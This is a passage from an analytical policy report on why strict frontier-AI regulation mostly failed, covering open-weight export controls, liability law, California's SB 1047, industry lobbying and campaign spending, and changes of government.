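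NTIA found, on the evidence available in mid-2024, that no model, open or closed, gave more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. It was less sure about cyberattacks, and thought the largest near-term effect might be on phishing and similar tricks. But nearly all the evidence came from models that were already public, and it revealed little about future models. NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the dangerous model had been released.

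NTIA therefore advised the government to monitor open weights but not restrict them for now. Officials would choose warning signs for each risk, set a threshold for each sign and decide in advance how they might respond. They would also measure the "policymaking runway", NTIA's term for the time between closed models gaining an ability and open models matching it. If closed models became able to find serious software flaws in January and open models did in September, the government would have eight months to act. Tests of closed models by the US AI Safety Institute would supply much of the warning.

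This recommendation was demanding, and NTIA said that the government did not yet have the capacity to carry it out. NTIA was also willing to make audits of some closed models compulsory. Its study followed the executive order in covering models with at least tens of billions of parameters. This left out capable smaller models such as Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters but already beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

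### The AI Diffusion Rule

Six months later, another part of the Commerce Department did restrict some weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the last week of Biden's presidency. According to *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) waived the licence for companies based in a small group of allied countries if they stored the weights securely and outside places such as China. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company had trained abroad, if the data centre used controlled American chips.

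The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) emphasised that publishing the weights needed no licence. A developer would have needed permission to send its weights to one company in India, but not to post them online for the world, including China. This was partly because US export rules have long exempted published information. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because guarding a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. Few if any finished models met the rule's definition in January 2025.

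The rule's larger effect would have been on chips. Eighteen allies could buy them without limit. In most other countries, buyers without special approval could together import the equivalent of up to 50,000 advanced chips, or 100,000 if their government aligned its export controls with American ones. Approved companies could buy far more, and small orders did not count toward these limits.

These country limits were not compute caps, because they did not limit the size of a training run. Fifty thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each sustaining about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. They could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months, and a larger one by running for longer.

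The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the rule's burden on companies and the offence it had caused dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. The statement did not mention weights, so the controls on them seem to have ended along with an unpopular policy on chips.

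The rule legally remained in place for another eighteen months. The GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors, found that Commerce had only ordered its officials not to enforce the rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally ended it on 19 November 2026. It deleted the export category for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. It also tightened the chip controls by requiring licences for chips going to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Trump administration was evidently willing to impose costly export controls, but it applied them to hardware rather than model weights.

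### From tolerating open models to promoting them

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) encourages open-weight models, arguing that they help start-ups, academic researchers and organisations with sensitive data, and that American ones could become a world standard. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some in the administration worried that China could benefit from shared American knowledge. The plan offers mostly practical help. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points to better access to computing power for researchers and a more efficient market for renting it.

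By August 2026, the research programme had supported more than 600 teams but the government had not created the market, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). By then the industry had split over open models. Anthropic's Amodei argued repeatedly that they were inherently unsafe, while Nvidia led other American companies in an alliance to defend them. Each position suits the company's business, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model.

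Defenders of open weights tried to prevent new restrictions in the second half of 2026. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies urged policymakers to avoid broad limits (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a similar appeal to lawmakers, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

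The case for an American ban had also weakened in one respect. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open weights. A US ban on publishing weights would bind American developers but leave Chinese models online. Washington could forbid Americans to use those models, but that would be a separate law and hard to enforce against someone with a copy at home. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only at certain chokepoints. Chip supply is an obvious candidate, because the largest models need many chips.

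In early December 2026, developers in the United States could still publish a frontier model's weights without federal permission. The federal framework for reviewing new models excluded open-weight models. The administration had briefly used export controls in June 2026 to limit foreigners' access to an Anthropic model, but that model's weights were not public.

### Can a government adopt advice to do nothing?

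NTIA's study advised against restricting open weights, and the United States did not restrict them. Counting this as uptake would be a mistake, because a government that had never heard of the study would have done the same. Counting inaction would also make studies that recommend less look more influential.

The Diffusion Rule's exemption for published weights is better evidence of NTIA's influence, because officials in the same department as NTIA had to decide whether to include it. But they might have made the same decision without NTIA, since published information had long been exempt. The Action Plan went further than NTIA had advised by promoting openness. NTIA had considered doing so as a separate policy but chose monitoring instead, partly because promotion could make the risks worse.

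Monitoring is the part of the advice that a government could put into effect, and the US government has done some of it. CAISI has evaluated two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and worked with AISI to assess the hacking abilities of a third, Kimi K3. But the Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use the results, and the government has not published thresholds that would trigger a restriction, so the monitoring counts as weakened uptake.

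### What a victim has to prove

Under liability law, a developer that expects to pay compensation for harm its model causes has a reason to prevent that harm, even if no official inspects the model. The legal rule determines how strong that reason is.

Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, in which Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. Leaving the precaution out is careless if

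B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss and P is the amount by which the precaution reduces the chance of that loss. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents an expected loss of $5 million, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. A developer that installs it owes nothing if the accident happens anyway.

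Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm even if it was careful. In the example, it would install the safeguard and still face $5 million in expected liability from the remaining risk, which gives it a reason to look for better safeguards or delay the release. Courts have long applied strict liability to activities such as blasting. With AI, strict liability would spare courts from deciding what careful development looks like, which is an advantage when experts have no agreed safety test. But it could also discourage releases whose benefits go mostly to other people.

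Both rules require proof that the model caused the harm, which can be very difficult. Let p₀ be the chance that an attack succeeds without the model and p₁ the chance with it. If the attack succeeds, and the model never makes success less likely, the probability that the model made the difference is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the model raises the chance from 4% to 6%, the result is one third. Civil courts usually require proof that causation is more likely than not, so on these figures every victim would lose, although the model was responsible for a third of the successful attacks. On statistics alone, a victim wins only if the model more than doubles the chance of success. The numerator, p₁ − p₀, is close to what NTIA called marginal risk, and it is as hard to measure in court as before a release.

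The victim also needs evidence held by the company, such as test results and records of the model's output. Several companies may have adapted the model before it reached the user, and if the user committed a crime with it, a court may treat the user's choice as the real cause of the harm. A developer with $100 billion also cannot fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become disasters, so that developers pay for such risks while they still can.

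### The European directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make AI liability cases easier to prove. It still required fault, so it was milder than the strict liability for high-risk AI that the European Parliament had called for in 2020. A court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the company refused, the court would presume that it had broken its duty of care.

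The directive would also have let courts presume part of the causal chain. A victim would have to show that the company had broken a duty meant to prevent that kind of harm, that the breach had probably influenced what the system did, and that the system's output had caused the damage. The court would then presume that the breach had caused the output, unless the company disproved it. This would have helped a patient misdiagnosed by a faulty diagnostic system more than the victims of a cyberattack, who would still have had to show that the model's output led to the damage.

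Negotiators largely set the proposal aside while they finished the AI Act. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it completed the withdrawal that October. Axel Voss, who led the Parliament's work on the directive, had wanted to continue.

Meanwhile the EU had passed a broader law, the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which received much less attention. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. It has its own rules on disclosing evidence and presuming causation, and member states must apply it to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial losses, which the abandoned directive, a fault-based law written for AI, could have helped victims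 to claim for. It also exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a business.

### Lawsuits without a new law

American victims can already sue under state tort law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. The parents of a 16-year-old who also died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had not caused his death and that he had misused it.

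These cases involve a known user and a long written record of conversations, but a victim of an AI-designed pathogen might not even know which model the attacker used. Ordinary tort law is therefore a real threat to developers in some cases but a weak one in others, including many of the catastrophes of greatest concern in the commissioned studies.

In 2023 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Senator Cruz blocked an attempt to pass the bill without a formal vote. In September 2025 Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under federal law for defective design or inadequate warnings.

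The Republican senator Cynthia Lummis had proposed partial immunity for developers that June. Under her RISE Act, a developer would not be liable when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer makes a mistake using its model, provided the developer has published technical details and did not act recklessly. The reasoning is that a trained professional can check the output if the developer is open about the model's limits. The client could still sue the professional but not the developer, which is best able to fix the model.

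State legislators were just as divided. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general sue developers over serious harm. A Rhode Island bill proposed strict liability for harm to people not using the model, but did not pass in 2025. Another California bill, SB 813, would have given certified developers a defence in court, much as Ball had suggested, but it stalled in committee. In 2026 an Illinois bill, SB 3444, proposed to protect frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or destroyed $1 billion of property. To qualify, developers would have to publish safety reports and not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly.

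In its March 2026 policy framework, the White House also asked Congress to set a national standard that would override some state AI laws, and to bar states from penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with their models.

Some narrower rules did pass. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who built or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation on other grounds. Another California law that took effect at the same time lets people sue the operators of companion chatbots that lack required safeguards, such as those for users who talk about suicide.

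### A cheap measure that failed anyway

New liability rules would have cost governments very little, so their failure counts strongly against public spending as the explanation.

The failure of strict liability proposals also fits poorly with the idea that Western governments rejected whatever took release decisions away from developers. A developer facing strict liability can still release a model whenever it likes, but there is no longer a limit on what the release might cost. A company can estimate the cost of a 30-day delay in advance. A 0.1% yearly chance of a $50 billion judgment costs $50 million a year on average, but that average matters little to a company that could not survive the judgment. The burden on companies can still explain the outcome if it includes this kind of open-ended risk.

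The work of passing a law explains part of the European case, since the Parliament and a large majority of national governments had to agree on the directive soon after negotiating the AI Act. But the EU did revise its product liability law, which affected many more companies.

Existing law probably made inaction easier. Judges can still hear claims if an AI liability bill fails, whereas a country has no public testers until it sets up a testing institute. Legislators could therefore leave hard questions about fault and causation to the courts without appearing to leave victims with nothing. This would also explain why Congress has passed neither the AI LEAD Act, which would create a new right to sue, nor the RISE Act, which would shield developers from some liability. If developers' financial interest had been decisive, the RISE Act should have done better than the AI LEAD Act.

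## How much did industry opposition matter?

Industry opposition is a common explanation for the failure of strict AI rules, although it fits the American liability bills poorly. Political scientists have a version of this explanation that is precise enough to test.

The American political scientist James Q. Wilson developed that version in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He asked whether the costs of a proposed rule would fall on a few people or on many, and whether its benefits would go to a few or to many. The answers give four kinds of politics, which Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001) lays out as a grid:

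- **Client politics:** a few gain and many pay a little, as with spending on rivers and harbours. Such measures tend to pass quietly.
- **Entrepreneurial politics:** a few pay and many gain a little, as when a government closes a tax loophole. Those who would pay organise against it.
- **Interest-group politics:** a few gain and a few others pay, so organised groups fight each other.
- **Majoritarian politics:** many pay and many gain, so nobody has much reason to organise.

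Pollution control is the usual example of entrepreneurial politics. As the Boston College political scientist Melnick describes the argument, people who want clean air are numerous and disorganised, and each stands to gain only a little, while the costs fall heavily on relatively few companies. Most strict proposals for frontier AI distribute benefits and costs in the same way.

| Measure | Who pays | Who gains | Resistance to expect |
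|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institute | Taxpayers, a little each | The public, and companies that get free tests | Little |
| Voluntary testing | Companies that agree to it, mostly in staff time | The public and the same companies | Little |
| Licensing | A few frontier developers | The public, and perhaps established companies if licences keep out rivals | Strong, unless the established companies expect to gain |
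| Compute cap | The largest developers and their chip suppliers | The public and slower rivals | Strongest |
| Stricter liability | Developers, without an upper limit | Future victims, who cannot organise in advance, and their lawyers | Strong |

These predictions fit the outcomes fairly well, but Wilson did not think companies always won. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students to study government agencies because he doubted the theory of regulatory capture. An advocate who rouses the public, often after a scandal, can defeat a well-organised industry. Congress passed a strict clean air law in 1970 over car makers' objections. Wilson's account therefore predicts who will resist a rule, but not whether they will succeed.

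*Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson 1980) points out that industry opposition is partly a response to changes in policy. A law that requires what companies already do adds little to their costs, so they have little reason to fight it. Frontier AI companies had already promised many of the practices that legislators later wanted to require.

### California's SB 1047

The best test of the theory is a California bill that reached the governor's desk in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it that February. In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, as well as versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of over $10 million.

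Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol setting out its tests and safeguards. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

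Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and protect whistleblowers. Companies renting out large amounts of computing power would have had to identify their customers. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. The attorney general could also have asked a court for damages or an order to stop the violation.

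The developer would have judged for itself whether the risk was reasonable and could have released the model without anyone's permission, so this was not licensing. But a court could later have found that judgement wrong, which would have limited the developer's control over release.

### Who was for it and who was against

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Former OpenAI employees and Elon Musk of xAI also backed it. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the start-up investor Y Combinator opposed it. They argued that compliance would be expensive, especially for start-ups, and that fear of liability would discourage companies from releasing open models (CalMatters, 2024). Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on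 the bill. Democratic leaders in Congress opposed it too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024).

The list of opponents only partly fits Wilson's account. Google, Meta and OpenAI would have borne the costs, but most of the start-ups that Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz fund would have been exempt. Those investors had an indirect interest, because many start-ups build on open models that larger companies give away. The investors may also have feared that the state would lower the thresholds later.

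Some of the opposition relied on false or exaggerated claims. Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software. The bill at that point required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. But Brookings, a Washington think tank, explains that perjury in California means wilfully stating something one knows to be false, so an honest mistake would not have qualified.

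The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sent legislators a *Floor Alert* (2024) that called the bill "fundamentally flawed" and asked for a national approach. As evidence of good faith, it cited the many Chamber members that had signed the White House's voluntary commitments. Companies could thus use a voluntary measure to argue against a binding one.

### Two rounds of amendments

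Some amendments tightened the bill instead of conceding to its opponents. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) made several such changes. It removed an exemption for models that a developer judged harmless before training them. The Chamber had complained that nobody could make that judgement about a model that did not yet exist. The committee agreed, but it responded by extending the duties to every covered model, which the Chamber did not want. It also replaced a vague instruction to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models with a clear ban.

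The June version of the bill came closer to licensing than the final one. From 2028, it would have required a developer to get a certificate from an accredited private auditor before releasing a covered model. Legislators later dropped this requirement but brought the start of annual audits forward to 2026.

The second round of amendments, in August, mostly weakened the bill. Anthropic (2024) had written to the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July, offering its support if legislators made a long list of changes. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written by Nathan Calvin and published by the bill's sponsors, explains the changes legislators made. Comparing it with the letter shows which of these Anthropic had requested.

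| August change | Had Anthropic asked for it? | Reason Calvin gives | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new Frontier Model Division to oversee developers | Yes | Worries about institutional overhead | Weaker, though an existing agency took over its main tasks |
| Civil penalties only after harm or an imminent risk | Largely | Worries about premature enforcement | Weaker |
| No penalty of perjury | Yes | No new criminal liability | Weaker |
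| Quality of the safety protocol counts in judging reasonable care | Yes | A clearer legal standard | Gives companies a reason to write good protocols |
| No rules on uniform pricing | Yes | Feedback from start-ups and larger companies | Removes a duty with little bearing on safety |
| Fine-tuning exempt if it costs under $10 million | Roughly | Protection for open-source developers | Weaker for small developers |
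| Developers publish their protocols | Yes | The division that would have received them was gone | Stricter |
| Binding rules for auditors | No | Sound and independent audits | Stricter |

Anthropic's letter probably had some influence on the amendments, since it came three weeks before them and asked for several of them in detail. But it may not have caused every change it requested. Researchers, start-ups and open-source developers wanted some of the same things, and the pricing rule had so little to do with catastrophe that legislators might have removed it anyway.

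Legislators granted three of Anthropic's six main requests and part of a fourth. They kept the checks on cloud customers and most of the protection for whistleblowers, and refused a smaller request to extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but was not certain. News reports listed the company as a supporter, which made its position sound firmer than it was.

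The amendments won over hardly anyone else. OpenAI, Meta and the Chamber continued to oppose the bill, and the Chamber insisted that no amount of clarification could fix it.

### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed an early version 32 to 1 on 21 May, and two Assembly committees then approved it 8 to 0 and 9 to 1, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. The full Assembly passed the weaker version 48 to 16 on 28 August, with 15 members not voting, and the Senate agreed 30 to 9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Senate opposition therefore grew from one vote to nine while the bill became milder. Organised resistance may have persuaded some senators over the summer, but opponents remained far short of a majority in either house.

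Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence, and mentioned the US AI Safety Institute as one of the bodies gathering it. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe.

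Newsom's first objection has merit, because training compute is a poor measure of danger, but it is a reason to pass a law covering more models rather than to pass no law. It also cannot have been decisive, since a year later he signed SB 53, a milder law on frontier models that uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Senator Wiener's office complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

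In his veto message, the governor did not cite the companies' objections, but he began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor might protect such an industry without any lobbying, because the state depends on its jobs and taxes. Political scientists call this structural power, and its effect is hard to separate from that of lobbying because both discourage regulation. Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each house, including 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received there.

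Companies' objections did not always stop a bill, as with SB 53. Anthropic supported it, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted it amended, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators again made concessions, such as cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. SB 53 mainly required companies to disclose what they were doing and did not ban the release of unreasonably risky models, so it cost them much less.

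### Europe in 2023

Companies lobbied at least as hard over the EU's AI Act, with less success. The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained little about general-purpose models. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. By June 2023, when TIME published the paper, the European Parliament wanted specific duties for developers of general-purpose models. That month, more than 150 executives, including those of Siemens, Renault and Airbus, warned in an open letter that the Parliament's draft would damage European competitiveness.

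Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI that senior Commission officials disclosed in 2023. Industry accounted for 84, civil society for 12 and academics for one. The count shows that companies had far better access than their critics, but not what anyone asked for or whether officials agreed.

The most serious threat to the rules came from governments. In November 2023, in the final weeks of negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for general-purpose models themselves. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany had start-ups to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and had a financial stake in it. But the governments also had their own reasons to want a European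 alternative to American models, so lobbying does not fully explain their position.

The deal that negotiators reached on 8 December kept binding duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must provide some documentation, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. But the three governments won softer terms. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, and open models below the top tier are exempt from some of the paperwork. Less than three months later, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which weakened the argument that lighter rules would keep Europe independent of American companies.

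Wilson's account explains the resistance in Europe but not why the duties on general-purpose models passed anyway. One difference from California was that these duties were part of a much larger law, which the Parliament and most governments wanted to finish. Opponents would have had to risk the whole act to stop the duties.

### Companies that asked for rules

The simplest version of the industry explanation does not easily account for the events of May 2023. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency that month, when no senator had yet proposed one. A week later he said in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. The two statements are easier to reconcile if a company loses little by supporting regulation in general but may lose a lot from an actual bill. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 the following year fits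 this pattern.

Companies also disagreed with each other about SB 1047. Anthropic and Musk were on one side and OpenAI, Google and Meta were on the other, although all of them expected to train models large enough for the bill to cover. This split could fit Wilson's category of interest-group politics, in which a rule helps some companies at the expense of others. Anthropic had published a safety policy in 2023 and told legislators that SB 1047 would require something similar. Complying would therefore have been easier for Anthropic than for a rival that still had to write such a policy.

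Anthropic may equally have believed what it said about catastrophic risk. A company that wants safer AI and one that wants to burden its rivals would both support a law close to their own practice. Support for a rule that burdened a company more than its competitors would be stronger evidence of sincerity. Anthropic did not offer such support in 2024. In its July letter, it asked legislators to let each company decide the content of its safety policy, and to punish a bad policy mainly after a catastrophe.

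These disagreements made it easier to pass the milder laws. When one leading developer says a rule is affordable, its competitors cannot easily claim the rule would ruin them. No leading developer backed a compute cap or a ban on publishing weights, so legislators who wanted those measures had no such ally.

### Lobbyists and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Gold reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) that Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company.

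We cannot tell which rules a company wants from the size of its lobbying budget. Anthropic generally favoured stricter rules than OpenAI, yet it spent about 60% more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 ($3.53 million against $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*). Companies must list the subjects they lobbied on but not how much they spent on each, so Meta's total includes work on matters that have little to do with frontier AI.

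Most of this growth in lobbying came too late to explain the earlier failures. By the Project On Government Oversight's count, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent about $37 million on lobbying since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026, after the Senate's licensing proposals had stalled. But Google, Microsoft and Meta had large lobbying operations well before 2024, so AI companies did not lack representation.

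Far more money went into the November 2026 elections, mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and related groups. Not all of it was for campaigns; Anthropic, for example, gave millions to a non-profit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

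The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its main donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

Estimates of AI super PAC spending on races range from $72.3 million to $79 million. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, uses the lower figure and attributes $27.9 million to groups that favour light regulation and $44.4 million to groups that want more safety rules or are hostile to the industry. The side that wanted more regulation therefore spent about 60% more, contrary to the expectation that AI money would oppose regulation.

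Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's law on frontier models, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated a prominent legislator without electing an opponent of regulation.

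After that, the super PACs became more cautious. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) combined official spending records with independent ratings of how close each race was, and found that by late October only 5% of the money the super PACs had spent directly on races had gone to contested general elections. In the largest of those efforts, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

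### Looking for influence in the records

Both sides can find evidence of success in these results. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that AI and cryptocurrency committees could boast of unbeaten records in races their candidates were always going to win, while most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. For example, a committee that backs 40 candidates, each with a 95% chance of winning, can expect 38 victories even if its money has no effect.

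Defeats are just as hard to interpret. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, using their votes and statements, and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. That figure means little without knowing what share of the Republicans who won were also boosters. Voters were also angry about data centres, prices and President Trump, and it was a bad year for Republicans. A losing candidate who had money from the AI industry might have lost by more without it.

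Companies also hire more lobbyists when legislators propose more rules, so heavy spending may coincide with strict laws even when the lobbying is effective. A super PAC can influence members of Congress it never opposes, since they may drop a bill for fear of becoming its next target, and spending records would not show that influence. Cryptocurrency companies spent heavily in 2024 to punish critics and reward allies, and Leading the Future followed the same model.

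Interviews can reveal some of the influence those records miss. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts and categorized the kinds of influence they described. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its control of information. These counts reflect what the experts worry about and don't measure how often each method works. But agenda-setting would be especially effective with frontier AI, where even the British government's list of safety practices drew largely on the companies' own promises.

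Draft laws give more direct evidence of industry influence than spending totals, because anyone can compare a company's request with the text before and after it. For SB 1047, that comparison suggests that companies helped remove a proposed regulator from the bill and narrow the penalties, but it cannot explain the veto. The same comparison isn't possible for licensing in Congress, because the senators never produced a detailed bill.

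The effect of the 2026 campaign money on legislation is still unknown. The members elected in November take office in January 2027. They have seen Leading the Future spend $8.1 million to defeat one author of an AI law, but also lose the competitive general election on which it spent the most.

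## How much did elections and changes of government matter?

A new government can remove AI measures already in force or stop measures that would otherwise have passed. People say Donald Trump's return to the White House in January 2025 did both. Removing a measure leaves a record, such as an order cancelling an earlier one, but it is harder to show that a new government stopped a measure, because that depends on whether the old government would have finished what it had started.

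The same party stayed in power in Canada and Australia, unlike in the United States and Britain, so a change of governing party cannot explain what happened to the Canadian and Australian proposals.

| Country | Change in power | In force before | Pending before | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Biden to Trump, January 2025 | Executive Order 14110; the safety institute | A quarterly reporting rule; a bill to write the institute into law | Trump revoked the order; the rule and the bill lapsed; the institute continued |
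| United Kingdom | Conservatives to Labour, July 2024; Starmer to Burnham, 2026 | AISI and voluntary testing | No government bill on frontier AI | Labour kept AISI and promised binding rules, but has not passed them |
| Canada | Trudeau to Carney, March 2025 (both Liberal) | The safety institute | The AI and Data Act | The act died; the institute continued |
| Australia | None; Labor won re-election in May 2025 | A voluntary standard | Mandatory guardrails | Labor dropped the guardrails and founded an institute |

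### The order that Trump revoked

The revocation of Executive Order 14110 is unusually easy to trace to the 2024 election. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans called Biden's AI order dangerous and promised to repeal it. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, in an order that cancelled almost 80 of Biden's orders and memoranda. His opponent, Kamala Harris, had announced the US AI safety institute while she was vice-president and would almost certainly have kept the order.

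The main measure lost through the election was the duty to report large training runs and the results of safety tests. The Commerce Department had collected a first set of reports in early 2024, and that September it proposed a permanent rule requiring developers to report every quarter. It had not finished the rule when Trump took office, so the election probably stopped a measure that officials could have completed within months.

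Agencies had already carried out much of the rest of the order. Biden had given them dozens of tasks, many due within a year, and revoking the order did not undo what they had published, such as NTIA's study of open weights. Three days after revoking it, Trump told agencies to review what they had done under the order and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with his aim of American dominance in AI.

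### Why an order is easier to undo than a law

Biden used an executive order in 2023 because Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. A president can issue or cancel an order without a vote or a waiting period, so Biden could act quickly and Trump could reverse him in a day.

A regulation takes longer to repeal because the agency normally has to publish its plan, invite comments and explain its reasons, and opponents can sue if the explanation is poor. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because officials had not properly justified the repeal. If Commerce had finished its reporting rule in 2024, Trump's officials would have had to follow the same steps to repeal it. They could still have stopped enforcing the rule in the meantime, as they later did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

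Repealing a statute takes a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, and usually 60 votes in the Senate. One party last held the presidency, the House and 60 Senate seats for a few months in 2009 and early 2010. A hostile administration can weaken a statute by cutting its funding or neglecting to enforce it, but the law stays in place, and a later administration can enforce it without a new vote in Congress.

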